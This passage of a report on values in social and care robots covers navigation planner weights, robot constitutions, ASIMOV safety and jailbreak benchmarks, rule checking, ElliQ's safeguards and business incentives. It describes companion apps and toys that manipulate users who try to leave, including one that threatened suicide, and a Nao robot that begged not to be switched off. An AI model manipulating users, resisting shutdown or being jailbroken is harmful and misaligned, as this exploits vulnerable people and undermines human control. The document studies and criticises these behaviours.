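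| Path | Distance left | Consistency | Cost | Cost if all consistency scores are ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 - 1.1 = -0.5 | 0.6 - 0.11 = 0.49 |
| Yielding | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 - 4.4 = -3.2 | 1.2 - 0.44 = 0.76 |

With the original scores, the yielding path has the lower weighted total, so the robot yields. If the programmer measures consistency on a scale that makes every score ten times smaller, the direct path has the lower total, although the weights are still 11 and 2. The ratio of the weights, 5.5, therefore describes the relative influence of the two aims only when their scores vary by equal amounts. In the original example, both scores differ by 0.3 between the paths, so consistency changes the total by 3.3 and distance by 0.6. After the change of scale, consistency changes it by only 0.33.

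In the real planner, the scale varies because the momentum number depends on the distance between the robot and the person and on how fast they move. The same -11 therefore has more influence when a nurse hurries past than when a resident shuffles by. The code also sums the reward over every step of the predicted path.

A team can learn more by varying the weight and watching which path the robot chooses. In the example with the original scores, the two paths tie when the weight on consistency is 2, and the robot yields at any higher weight, so changing the weight from 11 to 3 would make no difference. Landuyt suggests giving care staff a slider to balance urgency against comfort, but a nurse could move it a long way without any effect and then see the robot's behaviour change suddenly. It would be more useful to tell staff how many seconds the robot will lose in a typical corridor to avoid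 changing sides, because they can judge whether that is too many.

### What people thought of the two planners

Landuyt compared the planners in three scenarios: a busy hallway, a narrow pass with a wheelchair user, and an emergency in which a nurse rushes towards the robot. In the simulations, social momentum produced much smoother movement than Nav2. Its typical jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 3 to 4 metres per second cubed in the hallway and the narrow pass, compared with 12 to 14 for Nav2. Landuyt treated anything below 5 as comfortable.

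The smoother planner also took longer paths. In the narrow pass, its route was about 1.5 times the straight-line distance, compared with 1.2 for Nav2. It often came within 0.45 metres of people, the range that researchers on personal space call the intimate zone. Nav2 generally kept further away in the busy hallway. A robot can score well on smoothness while passing uncomfortably close to people, so politeness has to be measured in more than one way.

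Twenty people, including care workers, managers and engineers, then watched videos of both planners and chose between them. Landuyt reports that hospital staff preferred Nav2, which kept its course, while people in care homes preferred social momentum, which made way. He concludes that no single setting can suit both places. But his own table of individual choices, which lists 16 of the 20 participants, does not show opposite preferences. These are the numbers who chose Nav2:

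| Setting | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care homes for older people (7 participants) | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Hospitals (6 participants) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Clinics and disability care (3 participants) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Majorities of both the hospital and care-home participants chose Nav2 for the hallway and the narrow pass, and social momentum for the emergency. For the hallway, three of the seven care-home participants chose social momentum, as did one of the six from hospitals. If the setting made no difference to people's choices, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about a third of the time.

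The stronger pattern is that people changed their minds when the situation became urgent. This suggests that a robot may need to adapt its behaviour to emergencies more than to different buildings. However, the interviewer may have influenced the result by asking participants, before they chose a planner for the emergency, which robot they would trust to get out of their way and which acted more like a supportive teammate.

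The comparison was also uneven, as Landuyt acknowledges. Nav2 is a mature system that plans around walls and dead ends, while his version of social momentum considered only the immediate surroundings. Some participants may have rejected it because it navigated poorly, not because of how it behaved around people. The table lists only one patient, so we learn little about how residents would feel with the robot beside them.

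Landuyt turned the results into separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes, but they contain contradictions. In one table, he recommends a small safety margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, but he later recommends the reverse. In the same table, he recommends that a care-home robot stop rather than steer around people, although he reports that people in care homes saw Nav2's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity. For hospitals, he recommends an average speed above 0.8 metres per second, twice the maximum speed of the robot he tested.

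A team that copied these guidelines into its specification could build the wrong robot while believing it had followed the evidence. But the errors are easy to find because Landuyt wrote requirements definite enough to check for contradictions, which would have been impossible with general advice such as "be attentive". Before the team builds anything, a second engineer should check that the requirements are consistent with each other, that the robot can meet them and that they match the data.

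### Written rules for robots that use language models

Landuyt could look up numbers in Tiago's planner, but when a language model decides what a robot says, an engineer cannot find a weight for privacy in the code. Developers can instead write rules in ordinary language for the model to apply. Google DeepMind's researchers call such a set of rules a robot constitution.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) proposes generating these rules from data instead of writing abstract laws like Asimov's. AI models draft rules against undesirable situations and summarise them into a constitution. An automatic process then amends the rules to improve a model's results on a test called ASIMOV. The amendments tend to make the rules more general, so they cover more situations but leave more to interpretation. For example, if a constitution forbids the robot to distress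 people, the model still has to determine whether a third reminder is distressing.

With this method, a model drafts rules from examples of hazards instead of interviews, so it is unlikely to produce a rule like the one nursing-home residents asked for, that the robot overtake on the left. A maker could use a model to find dangers that nobody mentioned in the interviews and add the residents' own rules by hand.

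ASIMOV has since grown into a family of tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses ASIMOV-2.0 to examine whether models understand, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. The test has separate parts on injuries, the limits of a particular robot's body, and dangers that develop in a video. Jindal and colleagues found that models performed differently with text than with images and video, and had trouble keeping to the limits of a robot's body. They also found that smaller or faster models usually did worse, which is a problem when a robot has to react before somebody falls.

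According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every major model in that test exceeded the physical limits of the robot's body in at least 30 per cent of cases. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, together with its model Gemini Robotics ER 2. The newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained* says it tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for clarification when needed.

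The latest addition is ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026, the same day that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest robot model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of such attempts. That is a very good result, but about one attempt in 200 still succeeded, and a care home with many robots and young visitors could see 200 attempts quite quickly.

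ASIMOV-2.0 covers physical danger, so these results are of little use in judging whether a robot respects most of the values that people named in the nursing home. For conversation, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes policies against hate speech, sexually explicit content and the disclosure of personal information. A robot could follow all of these policies and still nag a resident into going to therapy. A maker that has promised to respect refusals needs its own test, perhaps a few hundred simulated conversations in which residents refuse in different ways. It should publish how often the robot keeps pressing them.

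A written constitution can make good behaviour more likely, and a benchmark can measure how often the model behaves well under test conditions, but neither can guarantee what it will do next. Similarly, Google DeepMind's models can detect people entering a robot's working area and stop, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping near people would not help the guide robot much, because its job is to walk beside them.

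### Rules with exceptions

Some researchers want stricter rules than a language model can apply. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover, tell a robot how to respond to a particular event and when to make an exception. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the exceptions hedge clauses. They give more or less weight to principles such as privacy or autonomy, depending on the situation. For the guide robot, a team might write these invented rules:

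- When a resident refuses therapy, explain what the session is for, unless she has already refused once today. In that case, accept the refusal.
- When a resident refuses therapy, tell the therapist within five minutes.
- When a resident asks the robot to keep something to itself, tell nobody, unless she is in serious danger. In that case, call a nurse.

Each rule seems reasonable alone, but the rules can conflict. If a resident refuses therapy and asks the robot not to tell anyone, the robot has to both inform the therapist and keep quiet. Software can find such conflicts before the robot is used with residents. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rules into formal logic that standard reasoning programs can process. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) checks rules for an assistive robot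 called ALMI in two ways. One check looks for problems between pairs of rules, including problems of order and timing, and the other examines the whole set.

The check finds conflicts but does not show the team how to resolve them. If the therapist and the resident disagree about whether a refusal is confidential, the team has to go back to them. The 2026 study concludes that developers cannot build a compliant robot if they cannot find any stable combination of rules and robot abilities. This gives a team a clearer reason to stop than most other methods do.

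SLEEC rules also depend on the robot recognising the event. A resident who says "maybe later" may be refusing politely or asking for ten more minutes, but ordinary logic requires a yes or a no. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. The robot could then treat "maybe later" as a refusal to degree 0.6 and respond more cautiously than it would to a firm no. Somebody still has to choose the 0.6, and that choice can hide a value judgment, like the -11 in Tiago's planner.

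A program with correct information about the situation can guarantee that it selects the response the rules prescribe. This is a stronger guarantee than a constitution offers, but it covers only the events and responses on the list. Those in free conversation are much harder to list. For example, a robot might formally accept a refusal and then suggest a walk that leads past the therapy room. The logic also cannot show that the rules are good, and according to the 2023 study, an ethical review of the entire system remains essential.

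### ElliQ's layers of safeguards

ElliQ, the tabletop companion for older people, combines flexible language models with fixed rules. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports how ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, explained its safeguards. The company uses several language models and relies first on their suppliers' built-in filters. It adds its own ethics model, which intercepts medical advice and checks for sensitive subjects such as a mental health crisis. In those cases ElliQ can give a scripted response that lawyers have approved. A final set of hard-coded rules is meant to keep ElliQ's character benevolent and make sure users understand it is an AI.

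The layers fail in different ways, which is a good reason to have more than one. The suppliers' filters can change without any decision by Intuition Robotics, so the company has to test ElliQ again after each update. The ethics model may miss a crisis that someone describes indirectly. For example, an 80-year-old who says she has started giving her things away may be tidying up or planning to die. But once the model recognises a crisis, a script lets the company control the exact words, which no constitution can do.

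Hard-coded rules are the most predictable of the safeguards but the least flexible. A rule could reliably block the sentence "I am human", but the robot could still imply it by talking about its school days. Oitzman and Demaitre give no figures for how often any of the safeguards fails, so a buyer would have to ask the company.

If a doctor or relative recommends a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ also asks the user to agree before the goal takes effect. This is a good example of a value hierarchy because it turns autonomy into a step that an inspector could test. The inspector could set a goal from a relative's account, decline it on the robot and check whether the reminders begin anyway.

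The consent step covers only part of the value. ElliQ can also assess a person's independence from ordinary conversation, such as a chat about a trip to the market, and the resulting score can go to care providers or to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Someone who has agreed to walk more may not realise that a remark about shopping can become part of an assessment. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, says ElliQ is in touch with its users 45 times a day. Consent to a goal does not determine how often the robot may start a conversation or what it may infer from the answers, so a design team would need separate requirements for each.

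### Robots that reason about values

A more ambitious approach is to build robots that recognise values for themselves. *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023) is part of VALAWAI, a European project on AI that can follow a system of values and explain its behaviour in terms of those values. A value-aware vacuum cleaner, for instance, would stop making noise when its owner took an important call. The project bases its design on a theory of how consciousness arises in the brain, although Abbo and Belpaeme suggest "awareness" may be the more modest word for the result.

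Seventeen volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, were asked to design such a robot for the home. Most of the 12 designs included rules the robot could never break, such as not harming people. In nine of the designs, the robot would obey an owner or administrator when household members gave conflicting orders. One participant had the better idea of making the robot ask for reasons. If one person told it to clear the table and another told it not to, it would ask why and learn that the second person wanted another glass of water.

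That robot would handle the dinner table well, but the nursing home is harder. If the administrator is the care home, a robot that obeys its administrator will overrule residents whenever staff tell it to. The participants were young people imagining their own homes, and few would have had to think about living under somebody else's rules. Abbo and Belpaeme found that the participants were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and that many of their worries came from science fiction.

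Dignum and colleagues also want robots to reason about priorities, such as whether a user's health should come before her free will, and to explain their choices. An explanation would let a resident or her family challenge a decision. But being able to explain why it overruled someone does not give a robot the right to do so, and Dignum and colleagues insist that responsibility stays with people.

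They also describe simpler alternatives, in which a person makes the difficult decisions or the organisation arranges the surroundings so that the robot never faces them. For the walk back from therapy, the schedule could record the nurse's decision about each resident. The robot would only have to read the entry, and a resident who disagreed would know whom to ask.

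## Where the business model pulls against the values

A maker can write good rules for its robot and loosen them later because they cost too much. The strength of that temptation depends partly on how the robot earns money. There are five main ways, and each rewards behaviour that can damage particular values.

| How the robot earns money | Values under strain | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| One-off sale | Honesty, and later reliability | Buyers judge by first impressions, and the maker earns nothing afterwards to pay for servers |
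| Subscription | Autonomy, human contact | The maker earns more the longer people stay, so it gains if the robot is hard to leave |
| Data | Privacy | Every extra recording is something to sell or to train a model on |
| Selling in conversation | Trust | Some of the robot's suggestions earn a commission, and the user cannot tell which |
| Payment by a health system or state | Autonomy, privacy | The payer wants results and proof of them, whatever the user wants |

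### First impressions, data and friendly advice

A company that sells a robot outright has to win over people who have never lived with one, so an appealing face helps sales. In *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?* (2026), Yip and Macdonald used augmented reality to give Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a tail, a range of faces and sounds. They asked 24 volunteers to rank the combinations by how clearly they expressed an emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how appropriate they seemed. Animal-like and anime-like faces ranked highest, and faces created more of a connection than sounds.

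*Research could guide the future design of social robots* (University of Glasgow, 2026) reports that volunteers said it was very important to read the robot's emotions correctly, yet readability had little influence on the designs they preferred. The study measured appeal and empathy, not manipulation, and the volunteers did not take the robot home. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat sales as evidence of what people value, because buyers may choose a charming face even if they would have said that clarity mattered more.

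A talking robot usually has to send speech to a server, and a maker that can sell this data has a reason to keep more of it, which leaves users with less privacy. A question about a grandchild's birthday, for example, can keep the user company and also collect data. The National (2025) reported that Miko, which makes a robot for children aged five to ten, has warned customers that it "may share some data with third-party game developers and advertising partners". R.J. Cross of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that tests toys, told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that a toy may pick up any conversation around it. The recording can go to the toy's maker, the company that supplies the AI and perhaps others.

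A company that sells products through a robot's conversation makes money from the user's trust. Suppose an older man tells his robot that he can no longer hear his grandson on the phone. In the same friendly voice, the robot could suggest a hearing test or recommend a hearing aid whose manufacturer pays a commission. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that it may be unreasonable to expect people to understand and accept such risks, because a social robot easily gives the impression of a reciprocal relationship that does not exist. Telling him once that the robot carries advertising would therefore not be enough.

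Intuition Robotics has promised not to upsell ElliQ's users, but some toys are already used to sell to children. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, assessed three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It found that some toys marketed as a replacement for screen time steered children towards videos behind a paywall. Some also used virtual coins and gems to encourage spending.

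### When somebody else pays

A daughter or a public agency may pay for an older person's companion robot. New York State's Office for the Aging, for example, announced in 2022 that it would provide ElliQ to more than 800 older residents. Whoever pays can cancel, so the maker has more reason to please the payer than the person who talks to the robot.

Suppose a daughter pays for her mother's robot and wants a nightly report on meals, sleep and mood, but the mother would agree only to a message saying she is well. The maker may lose the daughter as a customer if it sends only that message. If it sends the full report, it loses nothing as long as the mother keeps the robot switched on, which she may do without knowing what the robot sends.

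An agency must justify spending public money on robots. Improvements in loneliness or health are slow and expensive to measure, but counting conversations per day is free. A maker can raise that number by having the robot talk more, and the agency will then report success even if the residents find the robot tiresome.

With toys, parents often don't get what they want. In a nationally representative poll that Common Sense Media cites, 22 per cent of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56 per cent explicitly did not. The toys offer companionship anyway, and parents pay for the toy their child becomes attached to. Common Sense Media describes toys that present themselves as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month. Once those hours are used up, a parent has to choose between paying for more and telling an upset child that she can't talk to the toy.

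Reports to the parents who pay for a robot may also be unreliable. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old made statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for parents. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. A parent who trusted the alerts would have given up some of the child's privacy without getting the protection they were meant to provide.

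### What a daily cap on prompts would cost

The pull of a subscription is easiest to see in an invented example. A companion robot costs $50 a month, and 3 per cent of its customers cancel each month. Of 100 customers who pay in the first month, 97 pay in the second, about 94 in the third, and so on. The average customer brings in:

50 + 50 × 0.97 + 50 × 0.97² + … = 50 ÷ 0.03 = $1,667

If only 2 per cent cancel each month, the same calculation gives 50 ÷ 0.02 = $2,500. Suppose that unlimited proactive prompts cause the drop from 3 to 2 per cent, because people who hear from the robot all day come to rely on it. A daily cap on prompts would push cancellations back up to 3 per cent and cost the company $833 per customer, or about $8.3 million for every 10,000 customers. The company will calculate that loss, but probably not how much users would benefit from a quiet afternoon.

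The $833 is uncertain because most of it arrives after the fifth year, when the robot may be broken or the company gone. In the first year, the average customer pays $538 with unlimited prompts and $510 with the cap, a difference of only $28. By the end of five years, the difference has grown to about $357. The cap would therefore barely change a firm's accounts this year, but it would matter immediately to a firm that raises money on forecasts of lifetime revenue.

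The $833 is also revenue, not profit. If running the language model and answering support calls costs $30 a month per customer, the cap reduces profit by $333 per customer, before counting the savings from fewer prompts. A looser cap might raise cancellations only half as much, to 2.5 per cent. Each customer would then bring in $2,000, so the cap would cost $500 in revenue instead of $833.

When an insurer pays for health outcomes, the maker no longer earns money just by keeping a customer. Suppose the insurer pays $60 for each month in which the user takes her medicine as prescribed and nothing for other months, and the cancellation rates stay at 2 per cent without the cap and 3 per cent with it. The cap's effect on the maker's income then depends on whether constant prompting helps people take their medicine or teaches them to ignore the robot.

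| Arrangement | Unlimited prompts | Daily cap | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 a month from the customer | $2,500 | $1,667 | -$833 |
| $60 per successful month; people tune out constant prompts (50 per cent of months succeed without the cap, 90 per cent with it) | $1,500 | $1,800 | +$300 |
| $60 per successful month; extra prompts help (90 per cent succeed without the cap, 75 per cent with it) | $2,700 | $1,500 | -$1,200 |

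In the second row, the company makes money by leaving people alone. In the third, it has a stronger reason to nag them than under the ordinary subscription. Payment for outcomes therefore protects users from ineffective prompts, but not from prompts that get them to do something they don't want to do. For example, a woman who has decided to stop taking a drug because of its side effects costs the company $60 a month until she changes her mind. The company might also prefer not to serve people who are likely to have poor results, even though they may need the most help.

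### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Much of the evidence on how companions keep people talking comes from software. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, with Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would let an app detect when a user is about to leave. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the rate rose above half in some of the longest ones.

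The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the reply. Five of the apps, which earned money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, sent manipulative replies in 374 of 1,000 cases. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was much larger than any of them had expected.

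The sixth app, Flourish, sent no manipulative replies in 200 conversations. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that the business model matters, but we can't tell from one app whether the reason was its income, its purpose or the way its developers instructed the model.

The audit also does not show that anyone ordered the tactics. A language model told to play an affectionate character might cling to users without further instructions, and a company that sees people staying longer has little reason to look into why. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes a similar "sin of omission" among roboticists and AI designers, who often regard humanlikeness as a pleasant extra and overlook its effect on users.

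To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied the AI's reply and measured how long people stayed. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
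|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people about six times as long as a neutral goodbye and did not make them more likely to want to quit. A company guided by complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the cruder manipulation, the threats and the pleading, but keep the hint, which is the most effective kind.

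Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the effect of every tactic, because people wrote back to protest. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied again, and in three quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Many replied out of politeness, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not need an established relationship.

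The experiments were single sessions with paid strangers, and the largest effect was less than a minute and a half. They do not show that manipulative goodbyes reduce cancellations over months, which is what would bring in the $833.

The only evidence on longer relationships comes from personal accounts. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker connect this behaviour with the companies' need for profit, though they did not study the companies' decisions. They recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online,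 so dramatic cases are probably over-represented.

### From an app to a robot

A person can close an app, but a robot stays in the living room. It may detect that she is getting up and speak to her before she reaches the door, and it can start talking again when she comes back. People kept typing to a chatbot out of politeness, and they may find it harder to stop responding to a robot that has a face and turns to look at them. However, a tabletop robot cannot go with its owner to the shops, as a phone can.

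Experiments suggest that a robot's physical presence makes it more persuasive. In *The benefits of interactions with physically present robots over video-displayed agents* (2011), Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues had a robot ask people to put books in the rubbish bin. People were more likely to comply with this odd request when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on a live video link.

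Horstmann, Bock and colleagues came closer to the goodbye problem in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). They asked volunteers to switch off Nao, a small humanoid, after working with it. Nao begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of these left it on. The others hesitated longer than people who had heard no plea. The volunteers had only just met the robot, so the result is weak evidence about owners who have lived with one for a year. But it shows that some people will put a robot's plea before an instruction to switch it off.

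A robot can also hold people's attention while losing their trust. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, programmed a robot arm with five tricks used by Turkish ice cream sellers, who playfully pull the cone away as the customer reaches for it. Their 91 participants found the tricks enjoyable and engaging but trusted the robot less and felt less safe with it. These tricks were open and harmless, unlike a false plea of loneliness. A company that measured only engagement would have judged them a success and missed the loss of trust.

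### Toys that protest when the child leaves

AI toys are the best available evidence that the behaviour found in companion apps has reached physical products. PIRG tested four in 2025 and reported that two "at times discouraged us from leaving" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the toys as a rocket, a teddy bear and two small robots, sold for children aged three to 12.

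Common Sense Media found similar behaviour in January 2026. When a tester posing as a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to draw her back, which also used up the monthly allowance. When another tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it agreed. The testers were adults looking for problems, so their results show what the toys can do but not how often children encounter such behaviour. The organisation's finding that 27 per cent of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children has the same limitation. Among parents whose children use AI toys, only 4 per cent reported an inappropriate remark, but a third did not know whether there had been one.

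Long conversations can also weaken a toy's safeguards. In PIRG's tests of seven toys in November 2026, a stuffed panda and a toy rabbit gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Anything that keeps a child talking to such a toy therefore makes it more dangerous. A limit on session length would protect both the child's autonomy and her safety.

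Children do not always become attached to AI toys. University of Washington researchers watched eight children play with them, and UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes how the children's initial curiosity gave way to frustration and antipathy. A study of eight children at a university is too small to be reassuring, but it gives reason to doubt that a talking toy will captivate every child. The toys are still popular. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that Common Sense Media advises parents and teachers of children under five to avoid them.

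Makers can change this behaviour. PIRG's researchers found in 2026 that Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation, and that parents could turn off its chatbot completely. Giella reports that Amazon nevertheless removed toys made by Miko and at least seven other brands in early December, after more than 150 organisations and experts had asked it and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. California has passed a four-year moratorium on certain AI toys for children under 16, starting in January 2027, and New York has passed a five-year one for children aged 12 and under. AI companions for adults stayed on sale at Amazon, so an 80-year-old whose robot makes the same plea has no such protection.

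### When the maker shuts down

A robot that respects its owner's privacy and wishes may still hurt her when its maker goes out of business. Jibo, a home robot that turned its head to look at people, told jokes and danced, reached customers in 2017 at $899. The company ran out of money and sold its assets the following year. In March 2019, Jibo gave owners a farewell message because its servers were about to be shut down. Much of what it did depended on those servers, so owners stood to lose most of its abilities. In 2020 NTT Disruption, part of the Japanese telecoms group NTT, took over the product and announced plans to use it in healthcare and education.

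Embodied's Moxie was a robot meant to help children of about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024 the company announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it would close. Moxie relied on online language models to converse, so families who had paid about $800 would soon have a robot that couldn't talk, and most could not get a refund. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children. It then prepared an update that let owners connect Moxie to OpenMoxie, free software that runs on a home computer. This kept some of the robots working, but only for families who could install the software and set up their own account with a language model provider.

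Embodied's letter to help parents explain why the robot had stopped working shows that the company knew its customers had lost more than the $800 they had paid. *Death of a Robot* (2020), a study cited in *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), compared Twitter messages about robots that had stopped working, including Jibo, with messages about dead people and animals. After the researchers removed identifying details, readers took most of the messages to be about humans. People who post such messages are likely to be the most affected, so the study does not show how common grief is. An update can have a similar effect to a closure. De Freitas and colleagues report that users described something like grief when the chatbot Replika lost its erotic role-play.

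The risk that a robot will be shut down makes it harder to choose a business model. Suppose a maker earns $150 on each robot it sells and pays $5 a month for the server behind it. After 30 months the profit is gone, and everyone who keeps using the robot costs the company money. A subscription solves this problem because users pay for the servers, but it also gives the maker a reason to discourage them from leaving. A maker could avoid both problems by building a robot that runs without a server, though it would be less capable. If the company fails, owners lose more when the robot is a good companion, but a continuity plan can reduce the harm.

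### Whether respecting values pays

Some researchers think makers lose money by neglecting values. In *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* (2023), Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel note that social robots have been on the market for years without becoming a normal part of companies, healthcare or public institutions. They suggest that developers may have concentrated on technology and built in their own values by default. The humanoid Pepper, for example, has round edges for safety, few components to keep it affordable, and large manga-like eyes to look pleasant. It is unclear whether safety, affordability or a pleasant look mattered most to the people who had to work with Pepper. If they wanted discretion or help with a heavy workload, its maker had focused on the wrong things.

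On this account, interviews with residents and nurses are market research that engineers tend to skip. When people trust a robot, it stays in use, staff recommend it and the care home renews its contract. Even an expensive robot goes unused if it embarrasses residents in the lounge.

Schmiedel and colleagues argue from earlier literature and have no adoption data of their own. They cite research on smart electricity grids, where attention to sustainability helped acceptance and neglect of privacy hindered it. They also cite a news report that SoftBank had stopped producing Pepper as an example of what can go wrong when a maker leaves out stakeholders' values. But Pepper may also have failed because it could do too little for its price. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) mentions other obstacles. Humanoids run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a charge,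 which attention to values would not change, and software that reads emotions from faces performs worst on older faces.

The same article reports research finding that older people's acceptance of companion robots depended partly on whether they felt in control. That supports the commercial case more directly, since a cap on prompts or a robot that accepts a goodbye gives people control. The finding that pleading and threats made people want to quit an app also supports it. But hinting that there was one more thing to say did not have that effect, so companies' customers may not punish every tactic that works on them. Miko's experience is also discouraging. The company says PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards, but Amazon removed its toys along with the others.

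A second argument for commercial realism is that a company has to survive for its robot to help anyone. Embodied's closure took Moxie away from every child who used it, including those who were making progress. If a scrupulous maker gives up data sales, commissions and unlimited prompts and then goes bankrupt, its customers may turn to a rival that still does all three. Prompts may also be good for people. A widower who speaks to nobody all day may keep his subscription because he likes the robot's interruptions most, and a cap on prompts would take away something he values. The argument deserves weight, but a company can use it to excuse almost anything unless it has to support its claims with figures.

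In the invented example, the maker with a daily cap earns $1,667 per customer instead of $2,500. To make up the lost revenue, the maker would need its respect for users' time to attract 50% more customers, or to make existing customers willing to pay $75 a month instead of $50. No published evidence suggests an effect that large. If the maker were paid for outcomes instead, the cap might recover the revenue it loses.

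A maker could test this by capping the robot's daily prompts for 500 new users and leaving them unlimited for another 500, with users assigned at random and with their consent. If the invented cancellation rates were right, about 347 users with the cap and 392 without it would remain after a year, a gap large enough to detect. The maker should then let everyone choose either setting. If most of those with unlimited prompts keep them, they wanted the prompts. If that group stayed longer but most of them now choose the cap, the company has measured how much it was earning from prompts its users did not want.

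## What robot makers have promised

A maker that limits its robot's prompts can announce the limit, which makes it harder to drop when money runs short. An ethics commitment is a public statement of what a maker or its robots will or will not do. Intuition Robotics has published a detailed one for ElliQ. In 2022 six other robotics companies jointly promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Those machines are not social robots, but the promise is a useful example because rivals made it together and there are now four years of results to examine.

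### From a founder's principles to a published code

In *Building a companion*, Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) trace ElliQ's code to principles that the company's founder drafted in 2016, before there was a product. The company tested the robot with about 200 older people in 2018 and 2019, launched it commercially in 2022 and revised the principles as problems came up.

Skuler (2024), writing as chief executive, describes one of these problems in *Why We Created An AI Code Of Ethics*. A government agency, a health plan or a relative often buys the robot, so the team asked itself, "Who is the master we serve?" If an older adult tells ElliQ that she feels unwell, the caregiver who pays for the robot may expect to hear about it. Skuler answered that the company is responsible to the older adult, and that ElliQ shares such information only with her explicit, informed consent.

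The team also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people mistake it for a human, as the wrong goal for the robot. That decision influenced both ElliQ's lamp-like body and the first principle of the code.

The current text dates from May 2026 and has six principles, including one on benevolence that the company added this year. Berlinger and colleagues identify no other specific change, so readers cannot tell whether the company has also softened or dropped an earlier promise. The company could let them check by keeping dated copies of every version online.

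### The six principles

Intuition Robotics' *AI Code of Ethics* makes three promises that could cost the company revenue: not to upsell, to limit how often ElliQ initiates interactions each day, and to share data only with permission. The other promises cost the company little, or are so general that it would be hard to tell whether the company had broken them.

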